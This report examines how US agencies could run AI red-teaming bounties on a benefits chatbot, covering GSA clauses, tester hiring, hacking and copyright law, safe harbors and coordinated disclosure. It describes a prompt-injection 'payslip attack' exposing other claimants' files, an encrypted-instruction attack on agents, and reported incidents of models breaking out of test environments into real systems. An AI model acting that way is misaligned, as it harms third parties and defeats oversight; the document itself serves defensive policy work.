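GSA conceded least on which terms take precedence. The Coalition wanted the clause to override commercial terms only where the security, integrity or confidentiality of government data was at stake. According to Mondaq (2026), the final text clarifies that the clause supplements the standard commercial contract terms but leaves the general override unchanged. But an override settles conflicts only between the parties to the contract. The clause in the March draft was written to prevail over the terms of any "Service Provider", defined as a company that "is not a party to the contract", so a developer that had not signed the contract would have had good reason to ignore the clause.

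### Does the right to assess extend to bounty researchers?

The March draft contained two provisions that might have let researchers test a system. One gave the government the right to run automated assessments. The other gave it a licence to use the system for "any lawful Government purpose", including use by "authorized Government personnel and contractors". The final clause keeps the right to run assessments.

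| Tester | March licence | Final right to assess |
|---|---|---|
| Agency employee running saved attacks automatically | Covered | Covered |
| Agency employee typing attacks by hand | Covered | Not covered, because the test is not automated |
| Firm the agency hires as a red team | Covered, if the agency authorises it | Probably covered when it runs automated tests for the agency |
| Researcher under contract to the bounty operator | Arguable | Arguable for automated tests the agency has ordered |
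| Member of the public who accepts the bounty's rules | Weak case | Very weak case |

The case for including researchers under the March licence depends on the word "contractors". The draft defined "Contractor", with a capital, as the company that contracts directly with GSA, so the lower-case "contractors" in the licence must mean other people who work for the government. A researcher who accepts a bounty's rules and follows them has arguably made a contract, and looking for security flaws is a lawful government purpose.

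A reseller would answer that the phrase pairs contractors with government personnel, which suggests people doing the agency's work under its direction, such as consultants in its offices. A stranger competing for a reward doesn't fit that description well. The licence also allowed access only "through agreed-upon methods", and the reseller could say it had never agreed to attacks. The agency could have strengthened its position by having the bounty operator sign up each researcher as a subcontractor and then authorising them by name. The draft also let the parties agree to revise the licence for a particular order, so they could have added bounty researchers explicitly.

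The licence also prohibited the system from refusing a request because of the supplier's or developer's discretionary policies. This would have complicated a bounty, because if a refusal could breach the contract, it would be hard to say when a jailbreak was a flaw.

GSA withdrew the broad licence in June after objections from industry, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*. Under the final clause, the government still gets a licence to use the model. The agency's lawyers should check GSA's memo to see who may use the model and for what. Unless the wording mentions outside testers or security testing, a reseller can reasonably argue that "use" covers ordinary questions, such as those about sick pay, but not attempts to break the model.

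The final right to assess belongs to the government and covers automated assessments, so it doesn't naturally describe a researcher improvising tests by hand. But the government may test for any factor it chooses, which could include resistance to hidden instructions, and it can get its test material from anyone.

That makes a limited bounty possible without any new clause. Researchers could develop attacks on an open-weight model or on a mock-up the agency had built, and submit them as files. Agency staff would run the files against the real assistant and pay for those that worked, so no outsider would use the reseller's product or have to accept the developer's terms. The drawback is that researchers would get little feedback and wait days for it, whereas someone attacking the assistant directly can learn from each refusal and adjust the next attempt. The agency would find flaws that carry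 over from one model to another but miss many that depend on the reseller's particular filter.

### Budget-office guidance and the European model clauses

Guidance from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) doesn't give researchers a stronger basis for testing. In April 2025, OMB replaced its 2024 memo on buying AI, M-24-18, with M-25-22. Under the newer memo, contracts should let agencies monitor and evaluate a system after they have bought it. The memo also directs agencies to let vendors do their own testing where appropriate, as BSA emphasised. A companion memo, M-25-21, requires testing before deployment and an impact assessment for "high-impact" uses of AI. The benefits assistant might not count as high-impact if it only explains the rules, but it probably would if caseworkers based their decisions on its summaries.

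A later memo, M-26-04, requires agencies to address two principles from a 2025 executive order, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, in their contracts. This helps explain why GSA's clause allows the government to test for bias and truthfulness, among other things. None of the three memos requires an agency to let outside researchers test models. An agency could use a bounty as part of its monitoring, but it couldn't use the memos to compel an unwilling supplier to take part.

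The European Commission publishes voluntary model contractual clauses for public bodies that buy AI, which an expert group updated in 2025. The fuller version, for high-risk systems, requires the supplier to cooperate with audits by the public body or by someone acting on its behalf. That wording covers a hired auditor more clearly than GSA's "the Government" does, and with small changes it could also cover a bounty operator. However, an audit checks whether the supplier has kept its promises, and a researcher who finds an unforeseen attack may not have shown that the supplier broke any of them. The clauses also don't solve the reseller's problem.

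### A participation clause for the benefits assistant

An agency that wants a bounty on its own assistant therefore has to write additional terms. The table gives one possible version for the running case and shows how the final GSA clause already helps.

| Element | Possible term | Help from the GSA clause |
|---|---|---|
| Systems and versions | The assistant, its filters and links, the model, and all successors | Notice of material changes |
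| Test environment | A copy with the live system's settings and invented claimants | Automated government tests, but no evident duty to supply a copy |
| Persons admitted | Anyone the agency or its bounty operator accepts under published rules | None that is clear |
| Waiver of terms | Reseller, developer and host waive bans on testing within scope | Precedence over the reseller's own terms |
| Account protection | No bans for tests within scope | None apparent |
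| Confidentiality | Covers trade secrets and personal data, not the existence of a flaw | Rules on who owns data and pre-existing material |
| Repair deadlines | Serious harm contained in three days; a repair plan in 30 | Power to suspend, but no evident deadline for repairs |
| Retesting | The agency reruns accepted attacks on every new version | Automated government tests |
| Publication | Allowed 90 days after the report, or sooner by agreement | None apparent |
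| Flow-down | Developer and host accept the terms in writing before award | Only for subcontractors that handle government data |
| Cost | Agency pays for test usage; suppliers pay for their own repairs | None apparent |

#### Systems, environment and people

The clause should define the assistant by its function, as "the service that answers claimants' questions and any model used in it", rather than by the model's version number, so that the permission to test still applies after an update. It should also require the reseller to tell researchers which version they are testing.

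Outsiders should work on a copy filled with invented claimants, so that a successful payslip attack reveals an invented address. The reseller could object to the expense of a second system, but it probably already has one for testing its own updates. A greater worry is that the copy may stop matching the live assistant. Researchers will report flaws that no longer exist if the reseller tightens the filter only on the live assistant, and will miss real flaws if it tightens the filter only on the copy. GSA's clause helps because the agency can use its own right to run an accepted attack on the live system, with a planted record as the target.

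The contract should let the agency and its bounty operator choose the researchers. A reseller that could veto individuals might exclude the researchers with the best record of finding faults in its products. But it could reasonably ask to exclude its competitors' employees, who might learn how its filters work.

#### Waiver and account protection

A waiver is most useful if researchers can rely on it. They are not parties to the agency's contract, so a promise made only to the agency might not help a researcher whom the developer threatens to sue. The agency and developer can state in the clause that the promise also benefits anyone who follows the bounty's rules, and the operator can print the promise in those rules. Even with this wording, the waiver cannot protect anyone from criminal prosecution.

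The clause should stop companies from closing accounts because of permitted tests, including any personal account the researcher has with the developer. It should not require companies to switch off their abuse filters. The filters help protect claimants, so a test without them would exaggerate the danger. The company could let the filters block individual requests but disable the automatic ban that normally follows. The reseller would also need the power to pause testing that threatened to bring down a service, and would have to give its reasons within, say, 24 hours.

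Test accounts should be separate from the account that serves claimants. If the developer's monitoring suspends a test account by mistake, the bounty stops but the assistant keeps working.

#### Using the findings

GSA's data rules could prevent a developer from using a bounty report to repair its model. The rules class the agency's inputs and the model's outputs as government data, which a supplier may not use to train or improve a model unless the contract expressly authorises it. Suppose a researcher working for the agency records 60 successful payslip attacks. The developer's obvious repair is to train the model on those examples until it ignores the hidden text, but the rules appear to forbid this.

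The Coalition warned that the June draft's paragraph on feedback created a similar problem, because a supplier that discovered a defect through automated monitoring of government work could not use the information to fix its commercial product. GSA later stopped claiming ownership of general improvements that do not derive from government data, but that doesn't help a developer whose repair derives directly from the agency's test records. The participation clause should therefore authorise the reseller and developer to use accepted reports for repair and testing, once the agency has checked that they contain no real claimant's data. It should also let their staff read the reports, because GSA's rules restrict human access to government data.

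The March draft treated the government's benchmarks and test data as government property, and a participation clause can do the same for saved attacks. If the agency changes suppliers, it can then run those attacks on the next assistant before signing the contract.

#### Repair, retesting and publication

A repair deadline has to distinguish between containing a flaw and fixing it. The reseller can promise to limit the assistant to the current claimant's file within three days, or to switch off uploads until it has done so, but it can't promise that the developer will retrain a model within a month. For the model itself, the clause could require the developer to reply within 30 days with either a plan or its reasons for not making a change. The agency can then decide whether the containment is good enough.

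The clause should also define what counts as a pass. If the attack fails 300 times in a row, the agency can be 95 per cent confident that it now works less than 1 per cent of the time, by the same arithmetic as for rare flaws. A limit of one in 1,000, which is more suitable for a flaw that reveals addresses, requires about 3,000 failures in a row. The agency should include some reworded versions of the attack, or the reseller could pass by blocking a single phrase.

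Suppliers will resist publication more than most of the other terms. Their one strong argument is that other customers with the same flaw may need longer than the benefits agency to protect themselves. The clause could allow one extension if the developer shows that it is working on a repair, but an unlimited right to postpone would amount to a veto on publication. Researchers would also have to remove the supplier's own material from what they publish. GSA's final definition of the government's data excludes a supplier's underlying content, so if the assistant prints its standing instructions during a test, that text may still belong to the reseller.

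#### Getting the developer to sign

Flow-down is the element most likely to fail. A reseller can promise to "use best efforts" to obtain the developer's consent, write one email, receive no answer and arguably have kept its promise. The agency would do better to require each bid to include a signed acceptance from the developer and the cloud host. If no bidder can supply one, the agency learns this before it commits any money and can decide whether to buy the assistant anyway.

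A single agency has little influence over a large developer, but GSA has more. The Coalition suggested that GSA negotiate terms directly with the leading model companies and publish a list of those that had accepted, so that resellers would not each have to negotiate separately. The Coalition wanted to spare its members that work, but the idea also suits a bounty well. One agreement between GSA and a developer could authorise researchers in any federal bounty to test that company's models, whichever reseller held the contract. CAISI already has agreements with developers for its own evaluations, so such negotiations are feasible, though giving access to government evaluators is a smaller concession than giving it to outside researchers.

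GSA can also change existing suppliers' terms through mass modifications to its largest group of contracts, the Multiple Award Schedule. National Law Review's *The GSA AI Clause Clock Is About to Start* (2026) explains that companies get 60 days to accept a modification, and that GSA can decline to extend the contract of a company that does not. Adding a participation clause this way could bind resellers quickly, but a reseller that accepted it to keep its contract would be no better able to commit the developer to testing.

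BSA drew attention to another obstacle for the Pentagon, section 1824 of the defence act for fiscal 2026. Once the department publishes a list of permitted clauses, it will be unable to require any others in subcontracts for commercial products and services. If a developer supplies its model to a reseller as a commercial product, a bounty clause under section 1542 would have to be on that list before the department could require the reseller to include it in the developer's subcontract. A direct agreement with the developer would avoid the restriction, because the developer would not be a subcontractor.

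Outside testing is easier to arrange for open-weight models. Their developers are the least likely to sign anything, but the reseller or host runs the model on its own machines, so researchers don't need access to the developer's service. The agency would still have to read the model's licence, which may restrict some uses. If two bidders were otherwise equal, being able to test without a developer's consent would be a reason to prefer the one with the open-weight model.

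#### Cost

The usage charges for a bounty are likely to be small. Suppose 200 researchers each hold 500 test conversations, and the agency reruns 50 accepted attacks 300 times on each of 12 new versions a year. The researchers would hold 100,000 conversations and the retests would add 180,000. At an assumed five cents each, these would cost $14,000, compared with $125,000 for rewards in the earlier budget. The reseller's staff time would probably cost more, since someone has to maintain the copy and answer questions about reports.

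If the contract doesn't mention the cost of supporting the bounty, the reseller may add a large margin for uncertainty or bill the agency for every report. The agency could ask bidders to list a fixed annual price for this support as a separate line in their bids. It could then compare those prices and see whether any bidder seems to have set a high one to discourage researchers.

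## Hiring, vetting and legally protecting the testers

In a participation clause, the supplier consents to testing. The agency also needs an agreement with the testers, or with a company that recruits them. This agreement sets out who may take part, what they earn and who bears the loss if a test goes wrong. It can protect testers from legal action by the agency, but it offers much less protection from action by the developer, a state prosecutor or a third party whose server a test has damaged.

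### Three ways to hire testers

The Pentagon has usually hired companies to run its bounties. In September 2016, five months after Hack the Pentagon opened, the department awarded HackerOne $219,600 for more work of this kind, according to SAM Daily's *Crowdsourced Vulnerability Discovery & Disclosure (CVDD)* (2016). The award was an order under a standing contract, which lets a department buy further bounties without starting a new procurement each time.

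In July 2023, CDAO sought a company to run its bias bounty. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon looking for contractors to set up AI ‘bias bounty’ programs* reported that the company would adapt the model to the task, publicise the contest, recruit and vet researchers, test their submissions, suggest remedies and enable the department to run such bounties itself. Companies had little more than a week to submit a two-page paper, and the best then pitched to contracting officers. Edwards (2023), in *CDAO Issues Industry Call for AI Bias Bounty Program*, noted that they should expect questions about their experience with bounties, defence work and tools for detecting bias.

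The bounty opened about six months after the deadline. CDAO could move quickly partly because it planned to use an "other transaction", an option that many civilian agencies lack. Judging reports was the bias bounty's weak point, and an agency can learn little from a pitch about how well a company does this, so the agency could also have bidders grade sample reports.

An ordinary competition can take longer, as it did when CISA bought a shared platform for receiving vulnerability reports. GSA asked for bids in August 2020, required a live demonstration, and also considered price and past performance (Brown and Ward, 2020, in *Tech and Government*). CISA (2020) announced that EnDyna had won the contract on 25 September. HackerOne then protested to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which hears challenges to federal contract awards, and the procurement stopped.

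GAO dismissed the protest in December, according to its *HackerOne, Inc. (47FRA20R0003)* (2020). A dismissal closes a case without a ruling on whether the award was sound. A related filing, of the kind protesters use to recover their costs, was withdrawn in January 2021. Protesters usually ask for costs after an agency has agreed to re-examine an award, and HigherGov's *47QFRA20C0012* dates the contract to February 2021, so GSA may have reconsidered its choice and then confirmed it. GAO's docket doesn't include the reasons. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Platform for Cyber Vulnerability Disclosure* (2021) reported the platform's release in June, about nine months after the first award. An agency that wants testing to begin when its assistant launches should hire the operator well in advance.

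GSA had reserved the contract, worth up to $13.5 million over five years, for small businesses. EnDyna held it, but invoices cited by HigherGov show that Bugcrowd worked on it as a subcontractor. This arrangement creates the same problem as buying through a reseller, because the agency has a contract with one company while another deals with the researchers. Duties on vetting, secrecy and conflicts of interest must also bind the company that does the work.

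A prize competition avoids much of this. Since 2010, the America COMPETES Reauthorization Act has given every federal agency broad authority to run one. Crawford and Wulkan (2021), in *Federal Prize Competitions*, counted 814 competitions held between 2010 and 2020. Of these, 71 concerned AI and offered $21 million in total, an average of about $296,000 each. The sponsor normally pays only for success, so the entrants bear most of the risk of failure.

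Suppose the benefits agency offers $100,000 in prizes and attracts 100 people who each work 40 hours. It gets 4,000 hours of testing at an average of $25 an hour, although most entrants earn nothing. The same money would buy about 667 hours from professionals at $150 an hour. But the entrants may spend much of their time finding the same flaws, and the agency cannot direct them to a neglected part of the system. The 2010 law also limits cash prizes to US citizens, permanent residents and US-based organisations, and requires entrants to carry insurance or show that they could pay for damage.

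A vetted team paid for its time suits work that is too laborious or sensitive for a contest. The agency might pay two security researchers and three former caseworkers to spend a month testing how the assistant handles unusual working patterns. They would be paid even if they reported no problems, but they would have less incentive than bounty hunters to keep looking after doing a respectable amount of work.

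| Route | What the agency pays for | Who bears the risk of finding nothing | Best use | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract with a bounty operator | The operator's service and each valid flaw | Mostly researchers | Continuous testing of a changing system | Slow to buy; the agency depends on the operator's judgement |
| Prize competition | The best entries | Entrants | Bodies of evidence on biased or wrong answers | Nationality limits; testing ends on a fixed date |
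| Vetted team | Hours worked | The agency | Sensitive systems and laborious checks | Few testers, with a narrower range of ideas |

The routes work well in sequence. A small team could remove the obvious flaws first, so that the agency doesn't spend its bounty money on them.

### When the operator also works for the developer

Bounty operators often work for both government agencies and AI developers. HackerOne (2026) names Anthropic and the US Department of Defense among its customers, and Bugcrowd has run OpenAI's bounty. If the benefits agency used a model from one of its operator's clients, the operator would be judging reports that might embarrass that client. It could mark a serious flaw as minor, or tell the developer about a report before the agency had seen it.

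If the agency refuses every operator that has an AI company as a client, it might have no experienced bidder left. It could instead require bidders to name their relevant clients, assign separate staff to the programme and withhold reports from the developer until the agency approves their release. The agency should make the final decision on each report's severity, or give that job to a firm with no connection to the developer.

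The agency can also audit the operator's rejections. If agency staff re-examine a random sample of 59 rejected reports and find no mistakes, they can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one in 20 of the operator's rejections were wrong. Without such a check, a biased operator is hard to detect, because the agency normally sees only the reports the operator accepts.

Testers can also have conflicts of interest. The agency should exclude the developer's employees, who may want to protect their product, and people with a financial interest in a competing bid. Excluding everyone who has tested for the developer would be excessive. OpenAI runs a network of outside red-teamers, and CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* reported that some contribute as little as five to ten hours a year. Such testers should only have to disclose that work,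 unless a confidentiality agreement with OpenAI would prevent them from telling the agency what they find.

A researcher may also be able to collect bounties from both the agency and the developer for the same flaw. If the agency pays $2,500 and the developer pays $7,500, a rule against reporting to both would encourage researchers to report only to the developer. The agency should allow both payments and treat a flaw as new if nobody has already reported it to the agency.

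### Matching vetting to access

An agency can admit anyone, invite people with a good record or require security clearances. The right choice depends on how much more access testers get than ordinary users. Anyone can already attack an assistant on a public website, so requiring a background check to test its public page would keep out honest researchers without stopping attackers. Background checks are useful when testers receive accounts, logs or technical documents that the public cannot get.

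| What testers can reach | Who could be admitted | Reasonable checks |
|---|---|---|
| The public assistant, used normally | Anyone, including under a pseudonym | Identity and sanctions checks before payment |
| A copy with invented claimants | Anyone who registers | Verified identity and agreement to the rules |
| The reseller's filters and standing instructions | Invited researchers | Conflict-of-interest check and confidentiality terms |
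| Real claimants' records | Agency staff or contractors who already qualify for access | The agency's usual background checks |
| A classified system | Cleared testers who need the access | A security clearance |

Foreign nationals can do the testing in the first two rows without seeing government data. If the agency excluded them, it would lose expertise, particularly in languages that its claimants speak. Sanctions law may still prevent the agency from paying people in certain countries, and export controls may restrict which technical documents foreign testers can receive. A foreign researcher who cannot be paid should still be able to report a flaw through the agency's disclosure policy. CISA's directive requires that policy to allow anonymous reports, as ExecutiveGov noted.

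Researchers can find most of the flaws in the running case without real data. The invented records should be as untidy as real ones, with missing dates, duplicate names and old document formats, because some failures occur only on such files. Invented records are less useful for finding errors that depend on rare combinations of facts in the real records, so agency staff have to look for those errors themselves.

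Testing a classified system requires keeping outside researchers further from it. They can attack an unclassified copy that uses the same commercial model, dummy documents and imitation tools. Cleared staff then repeat the successful attacks on the real system. Staff may be unable to tell the researchers the results, because the fact that an attack works there may itself be classified. The agency should therefore base payment on results from the copy and state before testing begins what researchers may publish.

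Cleared staff can also check whether the copy is a good substitute for the real system. If 40 attacks work on the copy but only one works on the real system, either the real system has better defences or the copy differs from it in an important way. To find out which, staff could test the copy with attacks that cleared testers found on the real system, if they can do so without revealing secrets. If those attacks fail on the copy, it is probably missing the features that make the real system vulnerable.

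### Hacking law and copyright law

The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), forbids accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access, and violators can be prosecuted or sued. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court narrowed the law's reach. It held that a police sergeant who searched a licence-plate database for money did not violate the act, despite his improper purpose, because he was entitled to use the database. Under the ruling, a person exceeds authorised access by obtaining information from files, folders or databases that are off limits to them. The court left open whether a contract can put something off limits or only a technical barrier can.

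For the benefits assistant, this makes some tests legally safer than others. A claimant who gets it to produce rude language is using a service open to her, although she may be breaking its terms. The payslip attack is riskier because it retrieves another person's file. A defence lawyer could argue that the assistant opened the file and the researcher only sent a document, but few researchers would want to be the first to make that argument in court.

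In May 2022 the Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research. Morrison Foerster's *Justice Department Revises Cyber Crime Charging Policy to Shield Good-Faith Security Research* discusses this change and others alongside *Van Buren*. To qualify, a researcher must design the work to avoid harm and use the results mainly to promote security or safety. Under the policy, breaching a website's terms of service is also not enough on its own for a federal charge. The policy would protect someone who ran the payslip attack carefully and reported it, but not someone who threatened to publish the method unless the agency paid more.

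The policy only instructs federal prosecutors, and a later administration can change it. A developer can still sue, and a state can still prosecute under its own computer-crime law. The policy's definition refers to security flaws, and HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, told CyberScoop that it does not necessarily apply to all AI research. The policy partly covers bias testing, which often needs invented identities, because it says that fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental sites do not by themselves justify charges. But a made-up claim on a live benefits system could break the separate law against false statements to the government. Researchers can avoid that risk by using the agency's invented claimants.

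Testers also face a risk under Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which generally forbids bypassing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, as the U.S. Copyright Office explains. Software counts as such a work. A wilful violation for private financial gain can be a crime, so a researcher hoping for a reward may be more exposed than an unpaid academic.

Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions from Section 1201. One exemption allows good-faith security research on software, including on someone else's computer system if its owner or operator has authorised the work. Blaze and Bellovin asked the U.S. Copyright Office to renew it in their 2026 *Petition to Renew a Current Exemption Under 17 U.S.C. § 1201*. The office plans to recommend renewing every current exemption except one for repairing medical devices, on which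 it wants more evidence, according to its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*. Renewed exemptions would run from October 2027 to October 2030. The first comments on proposals for new or wider exemptions are due on 7 December 2026.

In 2024 the Librarian of Congress refused a separate exemption for research into AI bias and other harmful output. Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reported that the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency had supported one, but that Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Copyright Office, concluded that the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control of their platforms, not from section 1201. HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* adds that the office found too little evidence that the section deterred research, and thought many of the methods did not bypass access controls.

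That reasoning helps bounty researchers even though the petition failed. In *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law welcomed the clarification that common techniques, such as jailbreak prompts, prompt injection and opening a new account, do not in themselves violate section 1201. The Center writes as an advocate, however, and a court could disagree with the office. A researcher who broke encryption to copy a model's weights would be in a much weaker legal position than one who used a jailbreak prompt.

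### What the agency's permission can waive

CISA already requires agencies to promise in their disclosure policies that they will not take legal action. A bounty's rules can repeat that promise and explicitly authorise the tests, but an agency can authorise only the testing it has the right to permit.

| Risk to the researcher | Can the agency remove it? | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| A suit by the agency | Yes | A clear promise in the published rules |
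| A hacking claim over the agency's own systems | Largely, by authorising the tests | A record of the scope on the day of the test |
| A claim by the reseller, developer or cloud host | No | Each company's written waiver |
| A copyright claim over the model's software | No, unless the agency owns the software | The owner's consent or an exemption |
| Suspension of an account with the developer | No | The developer's commitment not to suspend it |
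| Federal prosecution | Only in part; the agency cannot bind the Justice Department | Authorisation from every system owner and the good-faith policy |
| State or foreign prosecution | No, though its permission may be useful evidence | Legal advice in the researcher's own jurisdiction |
| Possession of illegal material | No | Rules that stop researchers from saving or sending it |
| Damage to an outsider's system | No | Isolation and insurance |

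The agency also can't promise to pay whatever a researcher might owe in a lawsuit, because US law generally bars federal agencies from taking on open-ended debts that Congress hasn't funded. The agency could instead pay an operator to buy insurance with a stated limit.

### Legal and technical safe harbors

The best-known proposal for closing these gaps, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), calls for two voluntary commitments from developers. Under the first, a legal safe harbor, a company would not sue good-faith researchers who follow its disclosure rules. It would treat their work as authorised under the CFAA, make no claim under section 1201 and waive conflicting terms of use. If someone else sued a researcher, the company would make it known that the researcher had acted in good faith.

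Under a technical safe harbor, the company would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts, and would restore any it suspended by mistake. To do this, it has to distinguish researchers from attackers, and the proposal includes two methods. Universities or non-profits could approve researchers in advance, give them access keys and take responsibility for any misuse. Or the company could run an open appeals process after a suspension, preferably with independent reviewers.

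Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney, an image generator company, repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its product reproduced copyrighted pictures. Lost subscriptions cost hundreds of dollars, and bans on payment cards and email addresses made it hard to open new accounts. Longpre and colleagues argued that such treatment leads researchers to delay their work, share results only with friends or choose safer but less important subjects. They also thought that companies' own access programmes favoured people with connections.

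Much of this evidence came from informal conversations, and the researchers acknowledged that their sample left out people who had been deterred entirely. Hacking Policy Council (2024), an industry group, told the Copyright Office that the many signatures on an open letter indicated a high likelihood of a chilling effect. The signatures are better evidence that people were concerned than that they abandoned research. Perlmutter concluded that the problem lay with the platforms, which also suggests that a technical safe harbor might help more than a promise not to sue under section 1201.

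Attackers could call themselves researchers to claim legal protection. Longpre and colleagues would make protection depend on what people had done, so anyone who stole data or sold an exploit would not qualify. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) likewise opposes blanket immunity and proposes that researchers show they met set conditions. A court can judge this afterwards, but a company's abuse monitoring has to act during an attack. A government bounty has an advantage because its operator can register test accounts with the developer before anyone uses them.

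Who judges whether a tester acted in good faith matters as much as how good faith is defined. In 2024 Anthropic and Meta reserved that decision for themselves, which Longpre and colleagues considered the most important thing to change. Small differences in wording can also narrow the protection. IBM's 2025 definition closely follows the Justice Department's but adds that researchers must avoid harm to IBM. A company could argue that an embarrassing publication harms it, so an agency that accepts such wording should limit "harm" to damage to systems, data or people.

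Developers have adopted parts of the proposal. OpenAI extended its safe harbor to academic research on model safety after reading an early draft, but the researchers still found its scope ambiguous. In 2025 many of the same researchers published *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which called for standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes with broad protection and a way to coordinate reports among companies. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* lists that paper among the recommendations behind the AI safe harbor it launched in January 2026. Organisations that adopt this safe harbor treat good-faith AI research as authorised, waive some restrictive terms and support researchers sued by third parties. They should not decide on their own what counts as good faith, or withdraw protection retroactively.

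HackerOne's safe harbor covers only systems that the adopting organisation owns or controls. The agency, reseller, developer and cloud host would each have to adopt it to cover the benefits assistant. Adopting it doesn't change a programme's scope, so researchers still have to check that the bounty includes the system they want to test.

Anthropic's disclosure policy could conflict with a bounty that requires repeated trials. According to CyberScoop, the policy expects researchers to do only what they need to prove that a vulnerability exists. Someone who ran the payslip attack 100 times to measure its success rate might seem to have exceeded that limit by continuing after the first success. The developer should therefore agree in advance to the number of trials in the bounty's rules.

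### Dangerous content and other people's data

If a researcher gets the assistant to produce detailed instructions for making a pathogen, the full record and many repetitions that the usual rules require would add to the danger. The researcher should stop after the first success, send the conversation's identification number through a secure channel and keep the answer private. Specialists chosen by the agency or developer can repeat the test and judge the content. The researcher should still receive full payment, or the rules would reward people for producing more dangerous material.

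Sexual images of children require a stricter rule because possessing them, or even submitting them as evidence, may be a crime. In their 2026 survey, Longpre and colleagues found that only one of 12 reporting systems gave specific guidance on this. The agency should forbid researchers from looking for such images and tell them not to take screenshots or attach files. If an image appears unexpectedly, the researcher should stop testing and contact the authority that handles such reports.

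In the second hard case, the assistant reveals a real person's address. The model rules in Longpre and colleagues' 2024 paper require the researcher to stop, report at once and delete every copy. Immediate deletion could prevent the agency from working out whose address it was. The researcher should record the time, the conversation number and the type of data, and delete everything else once the agency confirms that it has the log.

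Rewards must not undermine that rule. If exposing 50 addresses pays more than exposing one, some researchers will collect 50, and the Justice Department may no longer regard the work as designed to avoid harm. The agency should pay according to how many records the flaw could expose, which its staff can determine from the system's permissions. HackerOne suggests that clear authorisation may help distinguish research from a reportable data breach under some privacy laws. Even so, the agency should check whether anyone else used the flaw before it decides that claimants need no warning.

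### An AI agent that leaves the test environment

Researchers increasingly use AI agents to look for flaws, and the system under test may be an agent too. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, and Meta and Google confirmed similar incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* explained that the instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

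An agency should therefore never rely on an instruction to keep an agent inside a test. The test environment should block all outside connections except those on a short approved list, and contain imitations of any websites or mail servers the agent needs. It should contain no passwords that work elsewhere. Before each session, a script can try to contact an outside server that the agency controls, and the session should begin only if the attempt fails. A person also needs to be able to stop the agent immediately from outside the environment.

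These measures don't protect outsiders if a researcher runs an attacking agent outside the environment, such as on a home computer with an open internet connection. Researchers must connect from outside to test the public assistant, so the rules could require them to run the agent in a container that can reach only the assistant's address. Researchers who can't set up a container could test by hand or use one supplied by the operator.

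If an agent gets out anyway and enters a hospital's server, the agency could not have authorised that access, because the server belongs to the hospital. Under the CFAA, access generally has to be intentional to be a crime, so a researcher who did not know the agent could reach the server may have a good defence. That defence becomes much weaker if the researcher saw the hospital's name in the log and let the agent continue. The hospital might also sue for negligence, which does not require intent.

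The contracts should assign the cost to whoever controlled the barrier that failed. If the operator left a connection open, the operator and its insurer should pay. If the researcher disabled a block or moved the agent to another machine, the researcher should be responsible. If the reseller secretly gave the assistant a working password for an outside service, the reseller should pay. The hospital could still sue anyone it thought was at fault, but the contracts would determine who reimbursed whom.

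Making researchers liable for every accident would drive careful people away. With an average reward of $2,500, a one-in-1,000 chance of owing $5 million is an expected loss of $5,000, twice the reward. The operator's insurance should therefore cover researchers who follow the rules. If an agent escapes, they should keep that cover and their safe harbor as long as they stop it and report the escape immediately. Otherwise the person best placed to warn the hospital would have a reason not to.

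## Passing findings to cybersecurity agencies and suppliers

Once a researcher has reported a valid flaw, the agency has to tell everyone who can repair it or limit the damage, preferably before attackers find it. The usual method is coordinated disclosure, which means first telling those who can fix the flaw, then telling the public after an agreed time. Security researchers and software companies developed it for products that one company makes and can patch. It works less well for a model that many agencies share, and none of the US bodies that handle such reports can order a developer to retrain a model.

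### Coordinated disclosure and its limits

CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process* sets out five steps. CISA first collects reports, checks whether each flaw is real and looks for duplicates. It then studies the cause and the risk with the vendor. The vendor develops a fix, and users get time to install it where necessary. Finally, CISA, the vendor and the person who found the flaw disclose it at the same time. If a vendor doesn't respond or won't agree to a reasonable timetable, CISA may disclose the flaw as early as 45 days after first trying to contact the vendor, whether or not a fix exists.

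Even naming the product can be difficult when reporting a flaw in a model. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University handles many disclosure cases with CISA's support. Its *Vulnerability Reporting Form* has fields for the full product name and the version tested, but outside researchers may know only what an agency calls its assistant. If six agencies use different names for the same model, six reports of one flaw will look like reports of flaws in six products. The form has no field for the number of trials or the success rate, so researchers have to put both in the general description.

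A developer that hosts its own model can protect most of its customers with a single update, whereas with ordinary software each customer has to install a patch. The update doesn't help customers who stay on an older version or run their own copy of an open-weight model. The quickest remedy for the payslip attack is still to stop the assistant from opening any file except the current claimant's. Each agency's supplier has to make that change separately, so each agency needs a warning.

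Sharing an attack method with more organisations makes a leak more likely. Suppose each organisation has a 2 per cent chance of leaking it before the repair, independently of the others. With three organisations, the chance of a leak is 1 − 0.98³, or about 6 per cent. With 15 (six agencies, six resellers and three developers), it is 1 − 0.98¹⁵, or about 26 per cent. The benefits agency can reduce that risk by telling the other agencies what to restrict without telling them how the attack works.

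Some attacks also work on rival models. In August 2026 the security company Adversa AI published an attack that hides instructions in encrypted text, which an AI agent decrypts and then trusts. According to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a bulletin from the disclosure project disclose.io, the attack worked against both xAI's system and Google's Gemini. Success rates against Gemini had dropped significantly by August. xAI acknowledged the report in June but eleven weeks later still had not told Adversa when it would act.

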